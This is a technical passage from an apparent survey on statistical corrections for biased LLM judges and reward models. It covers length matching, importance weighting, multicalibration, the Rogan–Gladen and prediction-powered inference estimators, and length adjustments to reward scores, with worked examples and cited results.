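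Hu and colleagues argue that matching is therefore more reliable than regression, which gave the concise answers an adjusted win rate of 35.2% when people had given them 10.8%. This test is unfair because the regression estimates the win rate at equal length, while people were comparing answers of unequal length. The human win rate for matched answers is a better target. The regression missed it by 5.6 points for the concise answers and by 1.9 and 9.5 points for the others. Matching still did better, though the comparison isn't exact because matching also replaced the reference answers.

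Matching can help show how much of an improvement comes from length. Hu and colleagues tested three sizes of TÜLU 2, an open model, before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The training made answers roughly 80 words longer on average. It raised the smallest model's win rate by 4.7 points on AlpacaEval and 3.2 on the length-matched AdapAlpaca. For the largest model, the gains were 8.3 and 7.0 points. Most of the improvement therefore remained after matching, and the share that remained was greater in the larger models.

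Some length bias can remain within a band, since a 210-word answer may be compared with a 390-word reference. A bigger problem is that a reference written to a word count may be padded. If a question needs 50 words, a 900-word reference is mostly filler, and a chatbot that rambles for 900 words isn't penalized because the reference is padded too. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an answer to a given length can change its quality.

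Researchers can also build the matching into the test itself. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, both from the same model. The correct answers average 562 tokens and the incorrect ones 561, so a judge gets little help from preferring longer answers. Similar averages don't guarantee that each pair is well matched, but this design needs no later adjustment and no specially written references.

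### Importance weights and overlap

Importance weighting uses answers from one collection to estimate a result for another. Each answer *x* gets the weight

w(x) = q(x) ÷ p(x)

where p(x) is how common such answers are in the data and q(x) is how common they are in the collection of interest. This quantity is called the density ratio. The length-balanced win rate is a simple case. In the earlier example, the chatbot wrote the longer answer on 90.1% of prompts, and balancing treats the share as 50%. Each longer answer therefore gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.901, or 0.56, and each shorter one gets 0.5 ÷ 0.099, or about 5.

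The usual check on the weights is the effective sample size:

ESS = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

This equals the number of answers when all the weights are equal, and it falls as a few answers carry more of the total weight. In the example it is 288.

Although weights can make rare answers count for more, they can't replace a kind of answer that is missing from the data. If the chatbot had written the longer answer on all 805 prompts, no set of weights could show how it does when it writes the shorter one. The effective sample size wouldn't reveal the problem, because with equal weights it would still be 805.

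In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried to score new models using only the logged answers of an old one. They weighted each logged answer by the probability that the new model would have written it, divided by the probability for the old model. On 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, the effective sample size could be under 1% of the data. Smoothing the weights raised it to more than 80%, but the resulting scores put pairs of models in the right order only 47% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. When they instead generated fresh answers from each model and scored them with a judge calibrated on a labelled sample, they got the order right 94% of the time. The labels came from GPT-5, which stood in for human experts.

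Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure with a lower limit on the standard error. A slightly simplified version is

standard error ≥ σ × α ÷ √(β × n)

Here α is the share of the new model's answers in some region, β is the share of the old model's answers in that region, n is the number of logged answers, and σ is the least noise in the scores within the region. If the region holds 90% of the new model's answers but only 1% of the old model's, α ÷ √β is 9, so the error is at least nine times σ ÷ √n. Offsetting that factor of nine would take 81 times as many logged answers. Smoothing the weights cannot bring the error below this limit.

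Poor coverage was probably not the only cause in their experiment. The regions that held 90% of each new model's answers held between 19% and 49% of the old model's. By this simplified formula, coverage that low would at most roughly double the error. The full formula also includes a penalty for mismatch within the region, and the probabilities were unreliable. When the "new" model was a copy of the old one, the weights should all have been equal, but the effective sample size was only 26% of the data.

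Overlap also shrinks quickly when an evaluator selects answers. Best-of-N selection generates N answers to a prompt and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest. To estimate the quality of the selected answers from ordinary ones, an analyst can give each ordinary answer a weight of N × F^(N−1), where F is the share of the model's answers to the same prompt that score lower. When N is 256, an answer with a median score gets a weight of practically zero, and the highest-scoring one gets 256.

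Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, found that the effective sample size on 3,973 school mathematics problems fell to about 25 at N = 256 and about 10 at N = 512. At N = 256, accuracy estimates from weighting alone were typically off by 16 to 20 percentage points. Adding a model that predicts whether each answer is correct cut the typical error to between 4 and 10 points. Even then, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy only 75% to 90% of the time.

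### Reweighting the training examples

The weights described so far change a reported result but not the evaluator. A developer can also weight the examples used to train a reward model, so that mistakes on some of them count more during training. This is a mild data intervention because it doesn't change any answers or labels.

In the data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, for instance, answers with lists won 65.5% of their comparisons with answers without lists. A developer could weight the comparisons that the list won by 0.76 in the reward model's training loss, and those that it lost by 1.45. Lists would then win half of the weighted comparisons, which would weaken the training signal that favors lists in themselves.

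Reweighting corrects a trained model less reliably than it corrects an average. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one animal by as much as 256 to 1. The weights had a clear effect early on, but after enough passes through the data they no longer affected the share of images labelled as dogs. Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. The first figure is somewhat inflated because it compares majority votes of nine networks for each weighting, but the weights clearly had little lasting effect.

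Weights matter when a model can't fit every training example, because they determine which mistakes add least to the training loss. A large network can fit every example. Once it classifies them all correctly, further training with the standard loss makes it more confident, and the examples nearest the boundary between the classes come to have the most influence. The final boundary then depends on where those examples lie and hardly at all on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of this.

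Other researchers disagree about how general the problem is. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves that, for very wide networks, a broad class of reweighting methods produces nearly the same model as ordinary training, even if the weights change during training. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) attributes the problem to the standard loss rather than to network size, and finds that a loss whose penalty shrinks more slowly as confidence grows restores the weights' effect.

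One simpler remedy is to penalize large network parameters. Byrd and Lipton found that this restored some of the effect of weighting, though *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the amount depends on settings unrelated to the weights. Changing which examples a network is trained on had a clearer effect than weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the training images of one of two animals, the networks labelled more test images as the other, and weighting did not correct the imbalance. This suggests that a developer of a reward model could discard some of the comparisons in which the list was preferred, though this would shrink the training set.

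None of these experiments used reward models, where the problem may be milder. Byrd and Lipton also trained a language model to recognise paraphrases, and the effect of strong weights took more than 100 passes through the data to stabilise, whereas such models are normally trained for three or four. A reward model that stops after a few passes, before it has memorised the noisy human preferences in its training data, would probably still respond to weights. But a developer can't assume that a weight of two will have twice the effect, and should measure the bias again after training.

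### Multicalibration

Balancing on length does not correct a judge's preference for its own company's models, and stratifying by several features at once soon leaves some strata almost empty. Multicalibration can handle many overlapping groups at once. It adjusts the judge's stated confidence in each comparison rather than the comparison's weight.

A judge is calibrated if people prefer the first answer 70% of the time when the judge is 70% confident in it. A judge can be calibrated overall while being overconfident in long answers and underconfident in short ones. Multicalibration requires it to be calibrated within every group in a large collection. *A CallM Judge is a Better Judge* (Stradiotti, Davis and colleagues, 2026) applies multicalibration to judges with a method called CaLLM.

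A judge's bias in a group of comparisons can be defined by sorting the comparisons into bands by the judge's confidence that the first answer is better, then averaging the difference in each band between the human choice, coded as 1 or 0, and that confidence. The bias is the largest of these averages, ignoring the sign. Suppose the first answer is longer in every comparison in the group. If the judge is about 85% confident in that answer in one band, but people choose it only 60% of the time, the bias is at least about 25 points. Looking at each band separately prevents overconfidence in one from cancelling underconfidence in another.

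CaLLM starts from the judge's confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ, taken from a language model's internal activity. An algorithm called MCGrad searches these inputs for patterns in the judge's errors and corrects the confidence accordingly. Nobody has to specify length as a source of bias if the summary contains enough information for MCGrad to find the pattern.

The researchers prove a limit on the bias that can remain in any group. In each band of confidence, the limit is the sum of three parts, divided by how often the group appears in that band:

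- The calibration error that the algorithm still tolerates.
- The judge's error that the summary fails to capture, multiplied by the information about group membership that it fails to capture.
- The judge's systematic error that is still visible in the summary, multiplied by the error in the algorithm's best approximation of the group.

Because of the multiplication, the algorithm can sometimes correct the bias in a group without identifying the group. On the PKU benchmark, the researchers could predict a comparison's position group from the summary no better than chance, but CaLLM still cut the error due to position from 12.3 to 2.8. The division makes the guarantee weak for rare groups, much as a thin stratum makes a balanced win rate unstable.

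A developer who already suspects a bias can add a column for it, such as one recording whether the first answer is longer. This column identifies the group exactly, so the second and third parts disappear and only the tolerated calibration error is left.

Stradiotti and colleagues tested the method on five sets of comparisons, using the open model Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge. The table gives the error for length groups, which is roughly the worst accumulated gap between the judge's confidence and the human choices, and the share of comparisons that the judge got right:

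| Benchmark (comparisons) | Raw judge | Length regression | CaLLM | CaLLM, biases named | Accuracy, raw → CaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU (73,900) | 22.5 | 21.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 63% → 69% |
| Chatbot Arena (53,800) | 16.2 | 13.2 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 63% → 68% |
| PPE (10,200) | 16.1 | 14.5 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 64% → 67% |
| RewardBench (3,000) | 13.1 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 86% → 93% |
| MT-Bench (709) | 16.2 | 14.6 | 13.5 | 12.3 | 79% → 81% |

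CaLLM had the lowest error in 11 of 14 tests covering length bias, position bias and the judge's preference for its own model family. The three exceptions were all on the two smallest benchmarks. On RewardBench, asking the judge twice with the answers in opposite orders and averaging the results left less position bias than CaLLM did, until the researchers named the position groups.

The comparison with length regression unfairly favors CaLLM. Length regression, adapted from AlpacaEval, is designed to remove the influence of length altogether, while the error measure is based on agreement with people. CaLLM also learns from human choices in the same benchmark. A fairer test is against ordinary calibration methods that use the same labels but apply one correction to every comparison. CaLLM beat those methods in all 14 tests, so correcting by group seems to help.

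Some of the gain in accuracy may not come from removing bias. CaLLM's input includes a summary of the answers as well as the judge's confidence, so it can learn directly what the annotators liked. This helps it predict their choices, but it can also reproduce their mistakes. If people overrate long answers, a perfectly multicalibrated judge will too. The researchers also point out that their method finds patterns in the judge's errors but does not establish that length or any other feature caused them.

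The method works with closed judges because a separate model can supply the summary. When a small open model supplied it, the length error on PKU was 7.4, and naming the biases reduced the error to 2.4.

But CaLLM needs human labels or some other trusted record of which answer is better. The researchers fitted it on four-fifths of each benchmark, about 59,000 labelled comparisons for PKU and fewer than 600 for MT-Bench, and tested it on the rest. With so few labels, the length error on MT-Bench fell only from 16.2 to 13.5.

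## Correcting automated graders with human labels

Multicalibration corrects a judge's verdict on each comparison, and it can take tens of thousands of human labels. Developers often want something simpler, such as the share of a model's answers that are correct. A few hundred labelled answers may be enough to correct a grader's estimate of that share, as long as the grader makes the same mistakes on those answers as on the rest.

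### Sensitivity and specificity

Suppose a grader marks each answer correct or incorrect. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If a model gets half its answers right, this grader passes 0.9 × 50% + 0.3 × 50%, or 60% of them. In general,

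observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

where the observed rate is the share of answers the grader passes and the true rate is the share that are correct. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

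and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Here it converts the observed 60% back to (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.6, or 50%.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how well the grader separates right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. The grader also multiplies real differences in accuracy between models by J, so with a J of 0.6, a model that is 10 points more accurate than another scores only 6 points higher. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that raw scores are therefore too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. For this grader,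 the two kinds of mistake cancel out when a model's true accuracy is 75%.

The same idea works for scales with more than two grades. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that avoided extreme marks when scoring 1,000 conference papers on a six-point scale. It gave about 312 papers a "weak accept" when only 250 deserved one, and the correction lowered the count to about 265. The method has to estimate how often papers of each true grade receive each mark, so it requires many human labels when some grades are rare.

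Rare outcomes also cause problems on a two-point scale. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or dissimilar. On a labelled sample of 164 pairs, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. Wrongly calling three of 94 dissimilar pairs similar is compatible with a false-alarm rate from about 1% to 9%. If GPT-5.4 called 10% of pairs similar, the corrected figure would be about 8%, but the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate alone would allow a figure from 1% to 10%.

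The correction is useless if the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that looked for defects in the work of AI agents handling transactions. It flagged nothing in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the observed rate is zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number, however many defects the grader tends to miss.

### Prediction-powered inference

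The difference estimator doesn't use error rates. It adds the average gap between human and grader to the grader's own average:

estimate = grader's mean on the test answers + mean of (human score − grader's score) on the labelled sample

If the grader passes 60% of the labelled answers and humans pass 50%, the method subtracts the 10-point gap from the grader's average on the test answers. This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, a framework Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 for combining a few trusted labels with many machine predictions. The method works for any numerical score and doesn't require anyone to identify the bias, because length bias, self-bias and harshness all contribute to the gap.

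When the labelled sample is a random draw from the test answers, the estimator is right on average however bad the grader is. But a bad grader makes it imprecise, because the gap then varies a lot from one answer to the next. A refinement called PPI++ deals with this by adding a multiplier, λ:

estimate = human mean on the labelled sample + λ × (grader's mean on the test answers − grader's mean on the labelled sample)

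Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives the difference estimator. PPI++ uses the value that makes the estimate most precise, which is close to 0 for a poor grader. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that setting λ to 1 ÷ J turns the formula into Rogan–Gladen. The methods therefore differ only in how much they adjust the estimate for a gap between the grader's average on the test answers and its average on the labelled ones.

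### What has to stay the same

That reaction matters when the labelled sample isn't a random draw from the test answers. Lee and colleagues note that people usually label a fixed set of answers in advance, while new test answers keep arriving. Rogan–Gladen then assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets, while the difference estimator assumes the same of the average gap between the grader's scores and the human labels.

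Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and 50% of the answers in the labelled sample are correct. The grader passes 60% of the sample, so the difference estimator subtracts 10 points from later pass rates. If a better model then gets 80% of the test answers right, the grader passes 0.9 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%, or 78%. The difference estimator gives 68%, while Rogan–Gladen gives (0.78 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.6, or the correct 80%. The difference estimator fails because the gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy depends on how accurate the model is. A better model gives the grader fewer wrong answers to pass by mistake and more right ones to fail by mistake, so the right correction is now to add 2 points.

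Now suppose that 60% of the test answers are correct and that the grader's specificity on them has fallen to 0.5. The grader passes 0.9 × 60% + 0.5 × 40%, or 74%, of the answers. Rogan–Gladen still uses the old specificity, so it gives an accuracy of 73%. The unlabelled data can't reveal the error, because a model with 73% accuracy and a grader with its old specificity would have produced the same 74%. The difference estimator gives 64%, which is closer but still too high.

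| Method | λ | 80% correct, same error rates | 60% correct, lower specificity | What it assumes is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 50% | 50% | Share of correct answers |
| PPI++ | 0.625 | 61% | 59% | Chance that an answer with a given mark is correct |
| Difference estimator | 1 | 68% | 64% | Average gap between human and grader |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 80% | 73% | Sensitivity and specificity |

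PPI++ comes closest in the second case only by luck. With other numbers, a different method would have come closest.

Landesberg and Narayan found the same pattern as in the first case on about 10,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons. Their own calibration method converts each judge score to the human score that usually accompanies it. Like PPI++, it assumes that a given score means the same thing in the labelled sample and the test set. When the two sets were similar, the method's typical error was 0.9 points, against 3.2 for Rogan–Gladen. They then changed the share of positive labels in the labelled sample to 30% or 70%, while keeping it at about 51% in the test set. Their method's estimates moved 14 points towards the labelled sample, while Rogan–Gladen's average error stayed below 0.7 points. However, Rogan–Gladen is designed for this kind of shift, which changes only the mix of labels and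 leaves the judge's error rates the same.

Length bias could easily produce the second case. Suppose the grader wrongly passes 10% of short incorrect answers and 50% of long ones. If half the incorrect answers in the labelled sample are long, the grader's specificity on that sample is 0.7. For a model that gives only long answers, it falls to 0.5.

Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for short and long answers. For long answers in this example, J is 0.9 + 0.5 − 1, or 0.4, and the correction gives (0.74 + 0.5 − 1) ÷ 0.4, which is the true 60%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the error rates into a maximum-likelihood estimate and also offers a version in which they vary between groups of answers. Splitting the sample by length works only if someone suspects that length affects the grader's errors, and if the labelled sample has enough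 right and wrong answers of each length.

### Reusing labels for a new model

A developer who compares many models would like to label one model's answers and use those labels to correct the scores of all the others. This saves a lot of work if the grader marks every model's answers equally well.

Fiedler tested this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the right one. The answer key supplied the true labels, and a third of the questions served as the labelled sample. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets:

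| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

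In biology, Mistral Large, the judge, passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Using the labels on Qwen's answers to correct the scores of both models put Gemma's accuracy at 24%, when it was actually 77%. The correction made the error in the judge's raw score much larger, and the interval made the result look reliable. Some of the judge's apparent errors may have been justified, since it had to assess the reasoning and a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, but the corrected estimate is just as wrong either way.

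Fiedler derives a formula for the error that comes from borrowing another model's labels:

error = [true rate × change in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × change in specificity] ÷ J

Each change is the grader's rate on the new model minus its rate on the labelled model, and J is calculated from the labelled model's rates. In the earlier case, where specificity fell from 0.7 to 0.5, the formula gives an error of 0.4 × 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or 13 points. For Gemma in biology, it gives about −46 points, compared with an actual error of −52. Borrowing rates is most dangerous when the grader is poor, because J is then small and dividing by it makes the error larger.

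As a safeguard, Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model before sharing labels. This would have given a clear warning in biology, where Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. In mathematics, the difference between the two values could have been chance, even with about 430 labelled questions, yet the borrowed correction still wrongly found Gemma to be worse. Measuring J for every model also requires many of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

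PPI++ with each model's own labels did best overall, but its interval for biology missed the true difference. When J is close to zero, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human labels, so the miss could be due to an unrepresentative human-labeled third of the questions. This explanation is hard to check because Fiedler used a single random split.

Landesberg and Narayan test more directly whether a calibration carries over to a new model. They recommend labelling 50 to 200 of the new model's answers and checking whether the average gap between the labels and the calibrated scores is zero. In their main experiment, they calibrated a small judge, GPT-4.1 nano, on GPT-5's labels for answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The calibration passed the test for a second run of the same model, for the same model with a different prompt, and for the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a model set up to give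 unhelpful answers, whose quality it overestimated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The unhelpful model still ranked last.

The three passes are only modest evidence, because all three models were closely related to the one used for calibration. In a separate experiment on programming tasks, GPT-4o mini judged its own answers, and its scores were still 0.065 too high after calibration.

A check with few labels can also miss a large error. When the grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 scores a model that is right half the time, the average gap has a margin of error of about 12 points with 50 labels and 6 points with 200. A calibration that passes with 50 labels could still be off by 10 points. Because errors can cancel out in an average, Landesberg and Narayan suggest also checking the gap at different score levels when this matters.

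### Regression models of grader error

A regression can estimate the influence of length, model and subject together, without splitting the labelled answers into small groups. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois and colleagues propose fitting one to the human and automated scores at the same time. A version with the main terms is

underlying score = baseline + grader + model + grader-and-model pair + b × length

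The grader term measures how generous each grader is, whether human or AI. The model term measures how good each model's answers are. The term for each grader-model pair captures self-bias and other favouritism. The regression then converts the underlying score to a grade from 1 to 10 using cutpoints estimated from the data, so the step from 3 to 4 can differ in size from the step from 9 to 10.

In one of the paper's examples, Florence's grader is about equally harsh on two models, so she can still tell which is better. To check for favouritism, she adds a second AI grader from another company. Each grader seems to favour its own company's model, but the intervals overlap, so she would need more data to be sure.

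Measuring length bias against human agreement requires the regression to have separate length coefficients for humans and for the grader. The bias is the difference between the two coefficients.

The same regression can show whether graders disagree at random or in a consistent way. In another example, a standard measure of agreement between graders was below zero. It rose substantially once Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average harshness from the predicted scores, because most of the disagreement came from constant differences in how harshly the graders scored.

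All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they show how to interpret the regression but not how large these biases are in real graders or how well the correction works on them. The evidence from real data on including length is mixed. When Landesberg and Narayan added length to their calibration, the share of model pairs in the right order rose from 91.8% to 94.4%, but the typical error in the scores also rose, from 2.2 to 2.6 points.

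A regression correction also works only if its coefficients still hold for new answers. It can adjust for a new model's longer answers, but detecting whether the grader favours that model requires human labels for some of the model's answers.

### How precise the corrected average is

Correcting a bias usually makes an estimate less precise. If the grader has marked an unlimited number of test answers, the standard error of the Rogan–Gladen estimate is

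√[(1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀) ÷ m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁) ÷ m₁] ÷ J

Here θ is the true rate, q₁ is the sensitivity, q₀ is the specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers in the labelled sample. For the same grader, with a true rate of 50% and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the standard error is 4.6 points. If those 200 answers were a random sample of the test answers, the human labels alone would give a standard error of 3.5 points, so the developer would do better to ignore the grader. Lee and colleagues show that a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity must score above 85% on both before Rogan–Gladen can beat human labels alone.

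They tested the method on Chatbot Arena data for six older models, including GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B. Using GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, they estimated how often each model beat its opponents according to human voters. They split the comparisons at random 100 times, each time using 10% as the labelled sample and 90% as the test set. The correction removed most of the bias for all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits, depending on the model.

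Those intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. GPT-4's true win rate was 85% and Claude's was 79%, so intervals this wide can't reliably separate the two. Random splitting ensures that the judge's error rates are the same in both parts, apart from chance. The experiment therefore confirms that the intervals work when their assumption holds, but it can't show how often the assumption holds in practice.

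The correction sometimes improved the ranking of the six models and sometimes made it worse. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never put all six in the right order, while the corrected scores did so in 37% of the splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores got the order right in 86% of the splits and the corrected scores in only 46%. GPT-4.1's raw scores were already nearly right, so the noise from estimating its error rates on a small sample outweighed the bias the correction removed. With 40% of the comparisons labelled, the correction raised the share of splits ranked correctly from 61% to 75%.

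Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges against human-only labelling on comparisons involving one of the models, Alpaca-13B. None gave a more precise estimate than the human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 mini gave a more precise estimate of GPT-4's win rate than human-only labelling did. Newer judges may do better, but probably not by much on Chatbot Arena, because even an excellent judge can't reliably predict the visitors' noisy votes.

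Rogan–Gladen does badly in these comparisons partly because it uses the labelled answers only to estimate the grader's error rates, and not to estimate the model's accuracy directly. PPI++ uses them for both purposes when they are a random sample of the test answers. In the example with 200 labels, its standard error would be about 2.8 points, lower than that of either Rogan–Gladen or the labels alone. Rogan–Gladen is more useful when the labelled answers come from somewhere else and there is good reason to think the grader's error rates haven't changed.

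### The limit on label savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many human labels a grader can save at best. They assume that the labelled answers are a random sample from the model under test and that both human and grader mark each answer right or wrong. Each human label is then worth at most

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

labels without a grader, where ρ is the correlation between the human and automated marks. They prove that no unbiased method can do better, however many answers the grader marks. For the grader in the running example, ρ² is 0.375, so each label is worth at most 1.6, and 200 labels do the work of 320.

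Their main result is that if the judge agrees with the true marks no more often than the model gets its answers right, each human label is worth at most two. This condition is likely to hold for the newest models, which are often better than the judge. The limit can apply even when the judge is right most of the time. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge fails five of the right answers and passes five of the ten wrong ones. The judge agrees with the truth on 90% of the answers and gets the average exactly right. A judge that passed everything would also agree 90% of the time, but would give the developer no information. With the first judge, each human label is worth only about 1.25.

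Using such a judge without human labels can be much worse. Suppose the judge's answers serve as the answer key, and several newer models correctly answer every question the judge does, plus others. Each additional correct answer then lowers a newer model's score, because it differs from the judge's. Dorner and colleagues prove that this exactly reverses the models' ranking. Real models miss some questions the judge gets right, but when Llama 3 70B supplied the key for ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the ranking was still badly scrambled.

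The savings in their experiments were usually below the limit. On MMLU, adding the judge's grades increased the effective number of labels by a factor of less than two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for expert judges, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's confidence instead of a simple right or wrong raised the factor somewhat, to slightly more than two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the weaker Llama 3 70B, but it was still less than two when the same model judged Claude 3.5. All these models are now old, but the mathematical limit doesn't depend on which models are involved.

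The limit is less strict when grading an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the theoretical maximum rises from two to twenty. This could happen when the judge has a reference solution that the model never saw.

The limit applies to the labels needed for each model separately, so sharing labels between models can also save more than it suggests. Landesberg and Narayan labelled 5% of one model's answers and used the resulting calibration for all five models. This put 99% of model pairs in the right order at about a fourteenth of the cost of labelling every answer. However, ordering five models, one of them deliberately bad, is easier than estimating their scores precisely. The saving also depends on the calibration being accurate for the other models.

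## Adjusting reward-model scores without retraining

A few hundred labels can correct an average, but people mostly use a reward model to choose individual answers or to train other models. For those jobs, each score needs its own correction. The simplest is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount for every character:

adjusted score = score − 0.001 × length in characters

An answer 1,000 characters longer than its rival therefore starts one point behind. Several papers use this coefficient, and *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) applies it during reinforcement learning as a baseline for its own method. In that paper, a standard reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.533 with length, even though its training data showed no explicit preference for long answers.

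### Why one coefficient does not suit every model

Reward models use very different scales. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used five reward models to score the answers in RewardBench 2, a benchmark of good and bad answers to the same prompts. The average gap between good and bad answers was 20.2 points for one model from the Skywork family and 2.8 points for one from the Allen Institute for AI. A one-point length penalty is about 5% of the first gap but more than a third of the second. For an older model, built on a network called DeBERTa, good and bad answers both average about 0.51, so with this penalty its scores would reflect little except length.

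Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, tried the penalty on 33 reward models. The average absolute correlation between score and length fell only from 0.293 to 0.209, partly because the penalty made some models favour short answers. They also tried it on 46 models trained by direct preference optimisation, which can serve as reward models. Most of these produce scores so large that the penalty changed nothing.

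The right coefficient also depends on the answers being scored. In RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, 60% of the answer pairs differ in length by less than 600 characters. In AlpacaEval, fewer than 40% do, so the same penalty has a larger effect. A developer would have to tune the coefficient for each combination of reward model and answer set.

### Estimating the effect of length from the scores

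Huang and colleagues avoid this tuning by estimating the correction from the scores themselves. They assume that

score = true reward + bias(length)

where the bias is an unknown function of length. They estimate it by local regression, which draws a smooth curve through a plot of score against length without assuming a formula for the whole curve. To find its height at 600 characters, for example, the algorithm goes through four steps:

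1. Take the answers closest to 600 characters in length, usually a third of the collection.
2. Give each one a weight, which is highest at exactly 600 characters and falls to zero at the edge of the group.
3. Fit a straight line to their scores, using these weights, and read off its height at 600 characters.
4. Repeat the fit a few times with less weight on answers whose scores are far from the curve, so that a few odd scores don't distort it.

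The adjusted score is the original score minus the curve's value at that answer's length. The method needs no human labels and can process 300,000 answers in 30 seconds on a single processor. A simpler version subtracts the average score of answers of similar length, but it was less reliable and cut one model's RewardBench score from 71.5 to 49.9.

Suppose a reward model gives 5.0 to an answer of 1,800 characters and 4.6 to one of 600 characters. The longer answer leads by 0.4, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 60% chance that people prefer it. Now suppose the curve puts the usual score at 4.7 for 1,800 characters and 3.9 for 600. The adjusted scores are 5.0 − 4.7 = 0.3 for the longer answer and 4.6 − 3.9 = 0.7 for the shorter one. The shorter answer now leads by 0.4 because it beat the usual score for its length by more, and the chance that people prefer the longer one falls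 to 40%.

### When the curve contains real quality

The curve shows the average score at each length. Treating it as pure bias requires three assumptions:

- True quality is, on average, unrelated to length.
- The collection contains enough answers near every length, which is the overlap condition again.
- The bias changes gradually with length, because the regression would smooth over a sudden jump.

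With hundreds of thousands of answers, the second assumption is usually safe, except at extreme lengths. The third is plausible for most reward models, but it would fail for a model whose scores drop sharply once answers pass a certain length.

The first assumption is much more doubtful, and it fails on Huang and colleagues' own main benchmark, RewardBench. The shorter answer is the better one 60% of the time there, so a perfect evaluator would give short answers somewhat higher scores. The researchers also tried multiplying the curve by a constant before subtracting it. If the assumption held, the best constant should be about 1, but the largest average gain came at 1.4.

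In other collections, quality probably rises with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes its own length correction, acknowledges that people often rate thorough explanations above brief ones and sometimes explicitly ask for detail. Subtracting the curve then removes some of the credit that longer answers deserve.

The same two answers show how this happens. The curve rises by 0.8 between 600 and 1,800 characters. Suppose that longer answers in this collection are better by 0.6 on average, and that bias adds only 0.2. The longer answer's lead of 0.4 then consists of 0.2 of bias and 0.2 of real quality, so it should win. The calibration still subtracts the full 0.8 and chooses the shorter answer. In general,

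adjusted lead = true lead − average true lead at those two lengths

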